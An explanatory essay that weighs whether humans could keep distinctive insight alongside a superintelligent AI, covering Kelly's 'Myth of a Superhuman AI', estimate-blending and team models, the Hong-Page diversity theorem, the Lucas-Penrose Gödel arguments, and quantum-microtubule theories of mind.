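# Could humans keep distinctive insight next to a vastly superior artificial intelligence?

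## The argument that humans would keep something to contribute

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether people would still have ideas worth adding alongside a far more capable artificial intelligence. Those who think they would usually argue that brains and computers work so differently that each will see things the other misses. On this view, people could still contribute however wide the gap in ability, because their weaknesses would differ from the AI's.

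If the argument holds, human minds would still contribute to science and medicine after machines had overtaken them on most measures. Some writers hope this would also protect people, since an AI that needed human ideas would have a motive to keep the people who produce them, though only if humans do have distinctive insight. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) compares people with bees, whose importance to life on Earth has little to do with brainpower, and describes human conscious intelligence as a resource that an advanced AI could exploit but not take over.

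The American philosopher Mortimer Adler (2004), in *The Challenge to the Computer*, traces the challenge to machine-builders back to Descartes. He directs it at machines that simulate advanced human learning and problem-solving, not at computers that only carry out a program.

### The terms

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in a 2014 book. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes his definition, under which a superintelligence thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows some exceptions. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) is stricter, requiring that the system beat every human by a significant margin in all cognitive domains, or at least play optimally where nobody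 can do better, as in tic-tac-toe. Both definitions concern performance over a whole class of problems, so neither rules out an occasional human insight, just as the worse of two doctors can catch a case that the better one misses.

An insight is an idea, connection or judgement that moves a problem forward, as distinct from the work of carrying it out. If a family is searching drawers for a lost key, the insight is realising that the key may be in a coat that went to the cleaner's. A distinctive insight is one that humans reach and the AI does not, or that the AI could reach only by using substantially more resources.

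Architecture is how a thinking system is built: its parts, their connections, its way of learning, its body and its limits. A wind-up watch and a quartz watch can show the same time even though they have different architectures, one with a spring that slowly runs down and the other with a battery that dies without warning.

Adler worked out the distinction between degree and kind in some detail. As The Objective Standard, a journal, summarises it, two things differ in degree when they share a characteristic and one has more of it, so that something in between is always possible. They differ in kind when one has a defining characteristic that the other lacks. Adler also separated radical differences in kind, such as that between odd and even numbers, from superficial ones, which rest on a threshold. Ice turns to water once it absorbs enough heat, but adding two to an odd number never makes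 it even, however often it is repeated. With AI, it is useful to call a difference one in kind only if no amount of extra speed, memory, data or redesign would remove it. All other differences, including superficial ones like that between ice and water, then count as differences in degree.

It is hard to show that humans and AI differ in kind. Brains and present-day computers have different architectures, but if a new design would remove that difference, it is one of degree. *Vibe-Creation* (2026) holds that humans and generative AI are "not merely different in degree but different in kind", because humans have tacit knowledge (they know more than they can put into words) and a "thirst for meaning" that the paper treats as exclusively human. Tacit knowledge does not clearly distinguish humans from AI, since trained networks also have skills that nobody has managed to write down as rules.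 A thirst for meaning, even if only people have it, supports the argument only if it leads them to ideas that a machine without it would not find.

### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Brains and artificial systems work differently.
2. The difference leads them to different ideas.
3. Some of the human ideas are valuable.
4. The AI cannot get those ideas more cheaply another way.

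If all four are true, humans keep distinctive insight. But none of them follows from the ones before it.

Premise 1 is true of today's systems. In *Complementary Intelligence*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2026) recalls that DeepMind's early game-playing networks needed the equivalent of 38 days of play to learn an Atari game, which a person usually picks up in under an hour. He adds that changing the colours on the screen left such networks unable to play. It is less clear how deep the difference goes. The main evidence comes from comparing the internal patterns by which brains and networks encode the same pictures and sentences.

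Premise 2 needs its own evidence because two watches can have different works and still show the same time. Some internal differences do affect the output. Changing a few tiny elements of a photograph of a panda can lead an image-recognition network to label it a gibbon, though a person sees no change. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which the networks were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. People have blind spots too, including optical illusions. It is a separate question whether such differences extend from labelling pictures to having ideas about hard problems. The best evidence on that comes from chess and Go, and from tests of whether people and machines get the same questions wrong.

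To support premise 3, human ideas must be more than different, because most unusual ideas are bad. The value of a human idea also depends on what the AI already has, and one can calculate that value under simple assumptions. The practical tests are mathematics in 2026 and diagnosis by doctors and AI systems working together.

Premise 4 is the hardest to defend. It would hold if the physicist Roger Penrose were right that mathematicians can see truths beyond the reach of any computer. The copying of a fly's brain into a computer counts against it, since an AI that could run a copy of a human brain would have access to that human's ideas. The definition of superintelligence poses another difficulty. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would also design better machines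 than they do. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, makes a similar point about his three forms of superintelligence: a faster mind, a large organisation of minds, and a mind capable of tasks that humans cannot manage in practice. Each is good at different things at first, but any one of them could lead to the others. Premise 4 therefore has to hold against anything the AI could build as well as the AI itself.

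### Never, too costly, or not so far

"Cannot" in premise 4 can be read in three ways, and the strength of the conclusion depends on which is meant. It may mean that the AI could never reach the insight, whatever its resources, which requires a difference in kind. It may mean that the AI could reach the insight only with an impractical amount of resources, just as anyone could find the owner of a lost umbrella by calling every number in the phone book. Or it may mean that the AI could easily have the insight but hasn't so far, perhaps because nobody asked, or because its makers left out something they could add in the next version.

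People would have a permanent role only if AI could never produce some of the insights they can. If AI could produce them but doing so cost too much, people would have a role until the price fell. If AI hasn't produced them so far, that role might end within months.

When a present-day system fails at something, the failure directly supports only "not so far". The claim "too costly" also requires an estimate of what the other routes would take, and "never" requires an argument that no route exists. Writers on the subject often skip both steps. Togelius pictures each type of intelligence as an arrow with a direction as well as a length, and says that AI surpassed human intelligence long ago, many times, and also that "it never will". Much of his support is a list of what language models did badly in the spring of 2026: playing video games, forming lasting memories, and drawing new insights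 from their enormous stock of knowledge. He concedes that nobody knows whether the shortage of new insights is a fundamental limit, and that the memory problem has a solution, though one that will look quite different from today's language models. Before the end of the year, AI-made proofs in mathematics had made the complaint about new insights out of date.

The "never" depends on the claim that no machine's arrow will point in exactly the human direction. That is probably true, but it does not keep people ahead. Suppose people score 3 and 4 on the only two abilities, while a machine scores 10 and 5. The two arrows point about 27 degrees apart, yet the machine is ahead on both abilities. Measured along the human direction, the machine reaches 10 and the human reaches 5. In general, an arrow of length *L* at an angle *θ* to the human one reaches *L* cos *θ* along the human direction, which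 grows with *L* at any fixed angle smaller than a right angle. To stay ahead in something, people would need an ability on which the machine scores lower, and whether one exists is an empirical question about the machine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more careful, expecting people to keep outperforming machines at some things "as long as our architecture differs from that of AI". The condition matters because engineers change AI architectures, and a superintelligence could change them faster.

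Past claims about what AI cannot do have held up poorly. In March 2026, Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that resolving deep conjectures was "currently" out of reach of a fully autonomous AI, and that claim too was out of date within the year. They had also warned against resting human worth on such gaps, which they call a "god of the gaps" philosophy, in which the list of things only people can do keeps shrinking. They prefer to put human and artificial intelligence in the same basic category, as two planets rather than a centre and its satellites, with many differences that may complement each other. This view does not require a difference in kind, and it leaves open whether the differences will last.

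### Kelly's essay and the reply to it

One of the clearest popular statements of the argument is "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017), an essay by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly first argues that intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody considers squirrels more intelligent than people. Kelly describes each mind as a bundle of abilities and cites an engineering maxim that nothing can be the best at everything at once. Two centuries of industry have produced machines that run faster, lift more and cut better than any human, but no single machine that beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects that artificial minds will likewise outperform people at some tasks, but that no single one will do so at everything.

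The second point is about the limits of real hardware. A standard thesis in computer science holds that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation another can, given unlimited memory and time, and enthusiasts infer that silicon could think as people do. Kelly accepts the thesis but argues that because real machines have limited memory and must answer in real time, two systems running on very different hardware will not think alike at the same speed. On this view, human-like thought at a human pace would require something like living brain tissue. The closer that tissue came to a real brain, the less sense it would make to build it, since people can already have a child in nine months.

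This argument supports "too costly" rather than "never", since Kelly says outright that human thinking can be emulated in any medium if one ignores time and storage. Copying the way a person thinks may well take too much of both, but premise 4 is about the resources needed to reach the same idea by any method. Kelly's own example of flight illustrates the difference. Engineers didn't copy the flapping of birds but used propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying unknown in nature. Kelly uses the example to show how alien artificial minds will be, and it does support that, but it also shows that a different method can achieve the same result.

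Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this reply briefly on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book. They argue that even if some aspect of biological reasoning were very hard to put into a machine, an AI could do the same kind of work in a different way. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, found winning moves by a method quite unlike that of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, the important question is whether machines can predict and steer the world.

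*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to Kelly and the writer Erik Hoel, answers the maxim about trade-offs. It grants that nothing can be best at everything but attributes many of the brain's limits to biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and neurons much smaller than ours would misfire at random. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, which would be odd if each ability came at the expense of the rest. These points remove the reason for thinking that an artificial system's limits lie near human ones, though they leave open where those limits are.

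One party can be better than another on many dimensions at once. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* observes that playing centre field in baseball takes several separate skills, and that every major-league centre fielder is vastly better than the post's author at all of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, thinks an AI would not need to be better at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, and it has done them little good. Russell is writing about danger, but his example also applies to contribution. Chimpanzees may be better at something, but people don't need their help to remember phone numbers, because a notepad is cheaper. Premise 1 of the argument therefore holds for chimpanzees, but premise 4 fails.

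Kelly's last main point is that thinking alone cannot cure cancer, because cells grow at their own pace and experiments take time. That would slow a superintelligence down, but it would still need only laboratories and people or machines to work in them, not human ideas.

Kelly admits at the end that he could be wrong. He was arguing against the belief that a superintelligence is coming at all, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise think it more likely that AI will continue to combine superhuman strengths with odd gaps. If we assume a superintelligence, most of their argument no longer applies. The smaller claim that remains is that humans might still contribute particular ideas in fields where the AI is well ahead overall.

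Deep Blue gives a rough sense of how much room might remain for distinctive human insight. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the computer and the champion had "such different strengths, different weaknesses" that it was hard to predict how the match would go. In an interview that HackerNoon quotes, Kasparov put his own play at 90% intuition and positional judgement and the machine's at 95% computation, and said that the results matched "four times out of five". If that offhand figure is roughly right, Kasparov and the machine mostly arrived at the same move despite working very differently, and any distinctive human insight had to come from the remaining fifth, where the machine's move was sometimes better.

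## How much a weaker but different thinker can add

Kasparov and Deep Blue were nearly equal in strength, so either could have gained from the other's advice. When one party is far better, the other's different way of thinking adds much less. How much it adds depends on the task. The easiest case to work out is estimation, where each party guesses a number and someone combines the guesses.

### Blending two estimates

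Suppose an AI and a human each estimate the weight of a ship's cargo. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, but the AI's errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of *s* and the human's of *h*. The error correlation, *r*, is 0 if one party's error gives no clue to the other's, and 1 if the two errors always rise and fall in step. A blend gives the human's guess a weight *w* and the AI's guess the remaining 1 − *w*. The variance, or average squared error, is smallest when

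*w* = (*s*² − *rsh*) / (*s*² + *h*² − 2*rsh*),

and it then equals

*s*²*h*²(1 − *r*²) / (*s*² + *h*² − 2*rsh*).

With *s* = 1, a human whose errors are independent of the AI's and five times as large (*h* = 5) gets 3.8% of the weight and cuts the variance by 3.8%. If the human's independent errors are 50 times as large, the cut is 0.04%. These gains require the right weight, and simply averaging the two guesses at *h* = 5 would raise the variance from 1, for the AI alone, to 6.5.

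A small correlation between their errors removes the whole gain. The best weight on the human reaches zero when *r* equals *s*/*h*, so a weaker human's contribution is lost at a lower correlation. This happens at *r* = 0.2 when *h* = 5 and at *r* = 0.02 when *h* = 50.

Above that point, the best weight on the human's guess is negative. At *h* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the human makes many of the AI's mistakes in exaggerated form. If the human's guess is higher than the AI's, the AI's guess is probably too high as well, and the best estimate lies a little below the AI's. The best weight is −7%, which cuts the variance by 11%, more than an independent human would. The human is useful in the way a faulty gauge is useful to someone who knows its fault. Using the human's guess this way requires an accurate figure for the correlation, and few people would call the human's contribution insight.

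A crowd can do better than one person. If 25 people had independent errors five times the AI's, their average guess would be as accurate as the AI's, and averaging the two guesses would halve the variance. But people also share errors. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.2, even an unlimited crowd can cut the AI's variance by no more than 17%, and by no more than 0.2% if each person's errors are 50 times the AI's.

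Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI do better together than either does alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define this as the team having a lower average loss than both the human and the AI. They object that this condition ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to get it, and that nobody can check it until the right answers are known. A human who improves an estimate by 0.04% meets the condition, even if the improvement isn't worth the resources spent asking for the human's guess.

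### Problems that need only one success

The weaker party has a better chance of contributing in discovery, where one success is enough. A safe opens as soon as anyone finds the combination, no matter how many wrong ones the others have tried.

Suppose an AI solves 990 of 1,000 problems and a human solves 300. If their successes are independent, the human solves about 3 of the 10 problems the AI misses. If the human solves only problems that the AI also solves, the human solves none of those 10. Assuming independence is generous to the human, because the 10 are probably harder than most. The human will solve 3 or more only if some of those problems are fairly easy for people.

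The human's contribution also depends on whether anyone can check the answers. If a proof-checking program can test each solution, the 3 problems that only the human solves count in full, and the wrong answers do little harm. Without a check, someone has to choose between conflicting answers. If the human's and the AI's errors are independent, the AI is right and the human wrong on 693 problems, while the reverse is true on 3. Someone who can't identify those 3 should choose the AI's answer every time, so the human's contribution is lost.

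Geller and Misiurewicz (2023) offer a simple model of such teams in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*. Each problem has a set of relevant skills, out of a total of, say, 20. An agent has some chance of succeeding with each skill, and the team makes progress if any agent succeeds with a relevant one. In one example, two agents share the same two skills, each at strength 0.5, while two weaker agents have four different skills between them, each at strength 0.4. On the hardest problems, where only one skill is relevant, the weaker pair succeeds 8% of the time and the stronger pair 7.5%. On the easiest, where every skill is relevant, the stronger pair succeeds 94% of the time and the weaker pair 87%.

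The varied pair does better on hard problems because each member has skills that the other lacks entirely. If an AI has a strength of 0.99 in some skill, adding a human with a strength of 0.4 raises the team's chance of success with that skill only to 0.994. To add much, the human needs a skill in which the AI is weak. The human's attempt must also add more than another attempt by the AI, which might solve some of the problems it first failed to solve by using a second method or more time.

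### Shared evidence and double-counting

Both calculations take the error correlation as given. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models where it comes from. In the model, there is a large pool of independent clues about an unknown quantity. The human and the AI each have some of the clues, and each reports the average of its own. The informational overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the human also has. If the AI has 80 clues and the human has 16 of them, *λ* is 0.2.

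The marginal value of a source is how much it can lower someone's expected loss when they add it to what they already know and make the best possible use of it. This can be very different from its value alone. In one of Amin and colleagues' examples, two opinions that are of little use separately become useful together. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A single flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, a flag from both means an 83.1% chance.

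The doctor is valuable here partly because the AI is not very good. If the AI gave false alarms for only 0.001% of healthy people, its flag alone would mean a 98.6% chance of disease, and the doctor's flag would add little.

People also tend to misuse second opinions. Amin and colleagues assume that the human treats the AI's answer as entirely separate evidence, and so counts any shared clues twice. A doctor who has studied an X-ray may become overconfident when an AI agrees, forgetting that the AI looked at the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse. In their model, a weak AI makes the human's decisions worse whenever the human already has more than half of its clues.

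Suppose the human's clues carry as much information as the background knowledge both parties start with, and *λ* is 0.45. If the AI's clues are equally informative, the human using the AI has an expected squared error of 0.43, against 0.50 for either alone. If the AI's clues carry twice as much information, the error is 0.33 for the AI alone and 0.36 for the human using it. The human still benefits from the AI, but the AI alone is more accurate.

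As the overlap between the human and the AI grows, the period in which they do best together shrinks. At high overlap this period disappears, and the human alone does best until the AI overtakes them, after which the AI alone does best. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving while people's use of it stays the same.

The conclusion depends mainly on the double-counting. In their model, a human who allowed correctly for shared evidence would always add something, and automation would never be the best choice. They assume instead that the human makes the final decision by a fixed rule and never learns to discount the overlap. They also assume that a better AI takes more clues from the same pool, which keeps *λ* roughly constant, and that the pool holds enough clues for the AI to pass the point where it does better alone. If the AI ran out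 of clues first, the human would keep a role. But new sensors could give the AI clues that only people have now.

A superintelligence would probably not leave the final decision to someone who double-counts. It could ask people for their views, subtract what it already knew, and use the rest. Human input would then be harmless, but it might help very little. In the case above, with the better AI, perfect use of both answers would lower the error from 0.333 to 0.331. Also, much of what people add in this model is information rather than insight. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks exhausted, but a camera might show the same thing.

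### The theorem that diversity can beat ability

People have long argued that many different minds can match one very powerful mind. *The Black Box Fallacy*, a 2009 Foresight Institute blog post, claims that every way of thinking makes some insights easier and others harder, so human-level minds with varied specialities would probably do as well as any superintelligent machine.

The best-known mathematical result of this kind comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They treat a problem as a set of possible solutions, each with a value. A problem solver is a rule that starts from any solution and stops at one at least as good. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when none of them can find an improvement.

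*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how a weaker solver can help. There are four solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in rising order of value. The best solver can get from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*, but it gets stuck at *b*. A weaker solver can only get from *b* to *c*. Starting from *a*, neither can reach *d* alone, but together they can.

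The theorem's main conditions are that no solver always finds the best solution, that at least one solver can improve on any solution short of the best, and that a single solver has the highest average score. Under these conditions, a large enough group picked at random will beat an equally large group made up of the top scorers from an even larger random draw. The random group almost certainly includes every type of solver, so it never gets stuck short of the best solution, whereas the top scorers are all copies of the single best solver and get stuck in the same places.

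Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Their solvers differed only in the three step lengths they used to look ahead. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while groups of ten chosen at random reached 94.53.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the theorem. If two solutions have equal value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving anything, and the whole group can get stuck. Requiring that no two solutions be equally good fixes the error, but Thompson considers the repaired theorem trivial. With six types of solver, for example, it compares a group containing all six with a group of identical copies of the best one, and the conditions already guarantee that the first group always succeeds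 and the second sometimes fails.

She also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity, because groups she built to be as diverse as possible did worse than typical random groups. A solver that checked all 2,000 solutions would beat every group that sometimes missed the best one.

Defenders of the theorem have answered some of these objections. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, dismisses her criticisms as "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but grants that her point about randomness has value. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation and found that nine random solvers beat the nine best in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They also report that, contrary to Thompson, some deliberately diverse groups regularly beat random ones.

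But Grim and colleagues doubt that the "best" solvers were experts. Because the values were random, success on one problem did not predict success on the next, and the top scorers were just the luckiest. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar values, so that skill carried over from one problem to another, groups of experts usually won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* is even more sceptical. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

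### Applying the theorem to a superintelligence

The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, which is probably true even of a superintelligence, since it would still have finite time and memory. It also assumes that when a search gets stuck, some solver can always improve on the result, which is harder to accept. The theorem gives people a role only if that solver is sometimes a human and premise 4 already holds, so it cannot support premise 4.

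Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes a thousand copies of the best solver do no better than one, because they all take the same steps. Romaniega points out that a hundred copies of a great mathematician would divide up the work and build on each other's results, and shows that the theorem's conclusion no longer follows if copies can do this. An AI could also give each copy a different method.

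The solvers also differed little in ability. In one run that Hong and Page report in detail, the best scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so the random group gained variety while losing very little ability.

Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, calculates how large a gap in ability a group of voters can make up for by being more diverse. In this model, voters are less diverse the more often they copy an opinion leader. Suppose the voters in one group never copy anyone and are 40 percentage points more likely to approve the right option than any wrong one. Voters in a rival group have a larger margin when they decide for themselves, but they copy the leader 10% of the time. By Karge's formula, the first group's independence makes up for a difference of only about 16 points, so a rival with a margin above about 56 points has the better guaranteed chance of choosing correctly.

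Hong and Page acknowledge that their solvers cannot learn, and that solvers that could learn would have a reason to pick up a variety of methods. In Romaniega's example, the best solver needs to learn only the step from *b* to *c*, and then it can reach *d* without help.

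## Claims that a brain can know what no computer can

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that some human ideas lie beyond any machine that anyone could build, in which case learning would not help an AI reach them. Their arguments start from a theorem of logic or from the nature of conscious experience. Others have argued that a machine would take too long to learn to think as people do.

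### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, explicit enough that a program can check whether a proof follows them. Peano arithmetic, the standard example, has axioms for the whole numbers, addition and multiplication. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement.

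In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system containing basic arithmetic can prove every truth about the whole numbers. He gave each formula and each proof a code number, which turned statements about what the system can prove into statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, *G*, that amounts to "*G* has no proof in this system". If the system proved *G*, that proof would have a code number, and the system could also prove, by calculation, that a proof of *G* exists. It would then have proved both *G* and its opposite. A consistent system therefore does not prove *G*, and since that is what *G* states, *G* is true.

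Much of this reasoning can be formalized within the system, which can then prove "if this system is consistent, then *G*". If a consistent system could also prove its own consistency, it could prove *G*, which is impossible. This gives Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent system cannot prove the formula that expresses its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, starts from the idea that every machine is "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". The argument then has four steps:

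1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system, and its outputs correspond to the theorems.
2. If the machine is consistent, it can never produce the Gödel sentence of that system.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. The machine is therefore not a complete model of the person's mind.

An engineer could add the missing sentence as a new axiom, but that would make a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, and Lucas would repeat his argument against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes Lucas later describing the argument as a "schema" for refuting each proposed machine in turn. Lucas claimed only that the mind is better than each machine in one respect.

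Most critics reject step 3. A person can see that *G* is true if the system is consistent, but the machine can prove that too. To assert *G* outright, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a system that captured all of someone's reasoning might be as complex as the brain itself, and there is no reason to think anyone could tell whether it was consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf doubted that people could understand such a system well enough even to write down its Gödel sentence.

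People may also be inconsistent, in which case the theorem does not apply to them. Lucas replied that human contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", which people drop when they notice them, and that a truly inconsistent reasoner would believe anything. His reply does not address a contradiction so well hidden that nobody has ever reasoned from it.

People also have blind spots like the machine's. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone but Lucas can assert it consistently, yet nobody would conclude that everyone else's mind is of a higher kind than his.

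An AI need not restrict itself to the theorems of one formal system. It can judge that Peano arithmetic is consistent from the same evidence mathematicians use, and so accept that system's Gödel sentence. The AI's overall behaviour still corresponds to some vast formal system, but no person knows that this larger system is consistent either.

### Penrose's version

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid step 3 with an argument that he restated in a reply to nine critics (Penrose, 1996). Let *F* be a formal system containing every method of proof that people could in principle use. A mathematician who is shown *F* reasons, "If *F* captures my methods, then *F* proves only truths, because my methods do. The same goes for *F*′, which is *F* with the added statement that *F* captures my methods. So the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true. But I deduced that just from the assumption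 that *F* captures my methods, so *F*′ should be able to prove it too, which Gödel's theorem rules out." The contradiction seems to show that no such *F* exists.

Chalmers thinks the contradiction comes instead from the mathematician's certainty of being sound (proving only truths). Suppose a reasoner knows what it believes, knows that it draws simple logical consequences, and is certain that its beliefs are consistent. With some arithmetic, it can form a sentence *H* that amounts to "I do not believe *H*". The reasoner sees that believing *H* would lead it to contradict itself. Being certain of its consistency, it concludes that it does not believe *H*. But that conclusion is *H*, so it now believes *H* and has contradicted itself. The argument does not require the reasoner to be a computer, and would apply equally to an immaterial soul. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but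 cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose answers by limiting what the reasoner has to judge. His argument needs only statements that a particular computation never stops. One example is the statement that a computer searching for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will search for ever. *H* is not a statement of this form. A reasoner that judged only statements of this form, and always judged them correctly, could trust itself without contradiction.

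Logicians have since examined whether this restriction saves the argument. Shapiro argues in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that the reasoning seems to need a notion of truth that applies to every sentence, including sentences about truth. Such a notion is inconsistent, as the sentence "this sentence is false" illustrates. The usual ways of restricting it either break Penrose's argument or require further assumptions. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) built a formal theory of truth and provability that can express the whole argument, and proved that the argument is invalid in that theory.

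Penrose also answers critics who point to mathematicians' mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the flaw for 11 years. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable, and that he is concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse with it. This seems too strong, since engineers rely on arithmetic because it has worked, and would keep building bridges if a logician found a contradiction in some remote part of set theory. Penrose also grants that it may seem "not unreasonable" that actual mathematicians are computational even if their ideal is not, though he then asks how such beings could strive for the ideal. That concession matters here because only actual mathematicians could contribute to an AI's work.

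Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Koellner proved that his theory implies this either/or statement but can neither prove nor refute either alternative. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) likewise concludes that if human reasoning is computable and consistent, its power has an absolute limit. An AI might share that limit, but this would give people no advantage.

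### Recent results

A newer theorem does show that people can solve some problems that a particular AI can't. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. An accurate system never answers wrongly but may say "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and it reasons at human level if it can solve every problem that a person can provably solve.

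Their proof uses a program that queries the AI about whether the program itself will stop. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate AI therefore cannot answer yes, so the program stops. People who trust the AI can follow this reasoning and give the right answer, while the AI cannot. In another version, people have a short proof that a program will not stop within a given number of steps, but the AI must run for almost that many steps before it can answer.

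Something similar happens to a person who is asked, "Will you answer no to this question?" Neither yes nor no is correct, but a bystander who sees the person stay silent can give the right answer because of their position, not because they are wiser. A second AI that trusted the first could take the bystander's position, so the theorem does not give people a lasting role. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior.

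Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, raises a different objection to the Lucas-Penrose argument. He argues that Gödel's consistency formula is stronger than it needs to be. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also fit number systems that contain infinitely large numbers, and the formula covers these numbers even though none of them codes a real proof. Artemov describes a procedure that takes any actual proof in Peano arithmetic and produces a second proof that the first does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the procedure always works. He concludes that a formal system can verify its own consistency in the sense that matters.

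The result weakens the idea that machines have a special blind spot about themselves. It does not affect step 2 of Lucas's argument, because the Gödel sentence is still unprovable. Artemov also notes that a trick procedure could pass the same formal test even if the system were inconsistent, so someone still has to judge whether the consistency proof is genuine. An AI could judge this as well as a person, unless people have some extra faculty for it.

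### Quantum processes in the brain

Penrose thinks mathematicians do something that no computer can, and he looks for the explanation in physics. If he is right, their brains must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide one, because a conventional computer can simulate a quantum computer, though often very slowly. Penrose therefore appeals to a future theory of quantum gravity.

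Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the non-computable element in thought comes from the collapse of quantum superpositions in microtubules, hollow cylinders that help cells keep their shape. Microtubules are made of a protein called tubulin. On their theory, each tubulin molecule can be in a superposition of two shapes, meaning that it is in both at once. The two shapes place mass slightly differently, so gravity eventually makes the superposition collapse into one of them. The more molecules take part, the sooner this happens. For a billion tubulin molecules, spread over about a thousand neurons, they predicted a collapse after half a second.

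The superposition has to survive until gravity collapses it. Contact with surrounding particles also destroys superpositions, an effect called decoherence. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) calculates how quickly this would happen in a brain. A neuron that was both firing and resting would have about a million sodium ions both inside and outside its membrane at once. Collisions and electrical forces would end that state in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, the calculated time is about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Brain processes relevant to thought take between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ seconds, so even the microtubule state would vanish at least ten billion times too soon.

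In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accept that superpositions of whole neurons are unlikely but say that Tegmark modelled the wrong thing in microtubules. He assumed that the two superposed states lay 24 nanometres apart, whereas the theory separates them only by the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times less. With this and other changes, they calculate that a superposition lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least 5,000 times shorter than the half second in the example. They reach 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds only by supposing that ordered water and gel shield the microtubules.

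Other physicists have not been persuaded. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) agrees with Tegmark that any superpositions in the brain would fall short by many orders of magnitude. *Quantum Models of Mind* lists further estimates for microtubules of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, depending on the interaction considered.

In 2025 the neuroscientist Michael Wiest argued in the journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness* that experiments now support the microtubule theory. In one, which his group published in 2024, rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This is some evidence that anaesthetics act partly through microtubules, but not that superpositions last long enough there, and still less that anything non-computable happens when they collapse.

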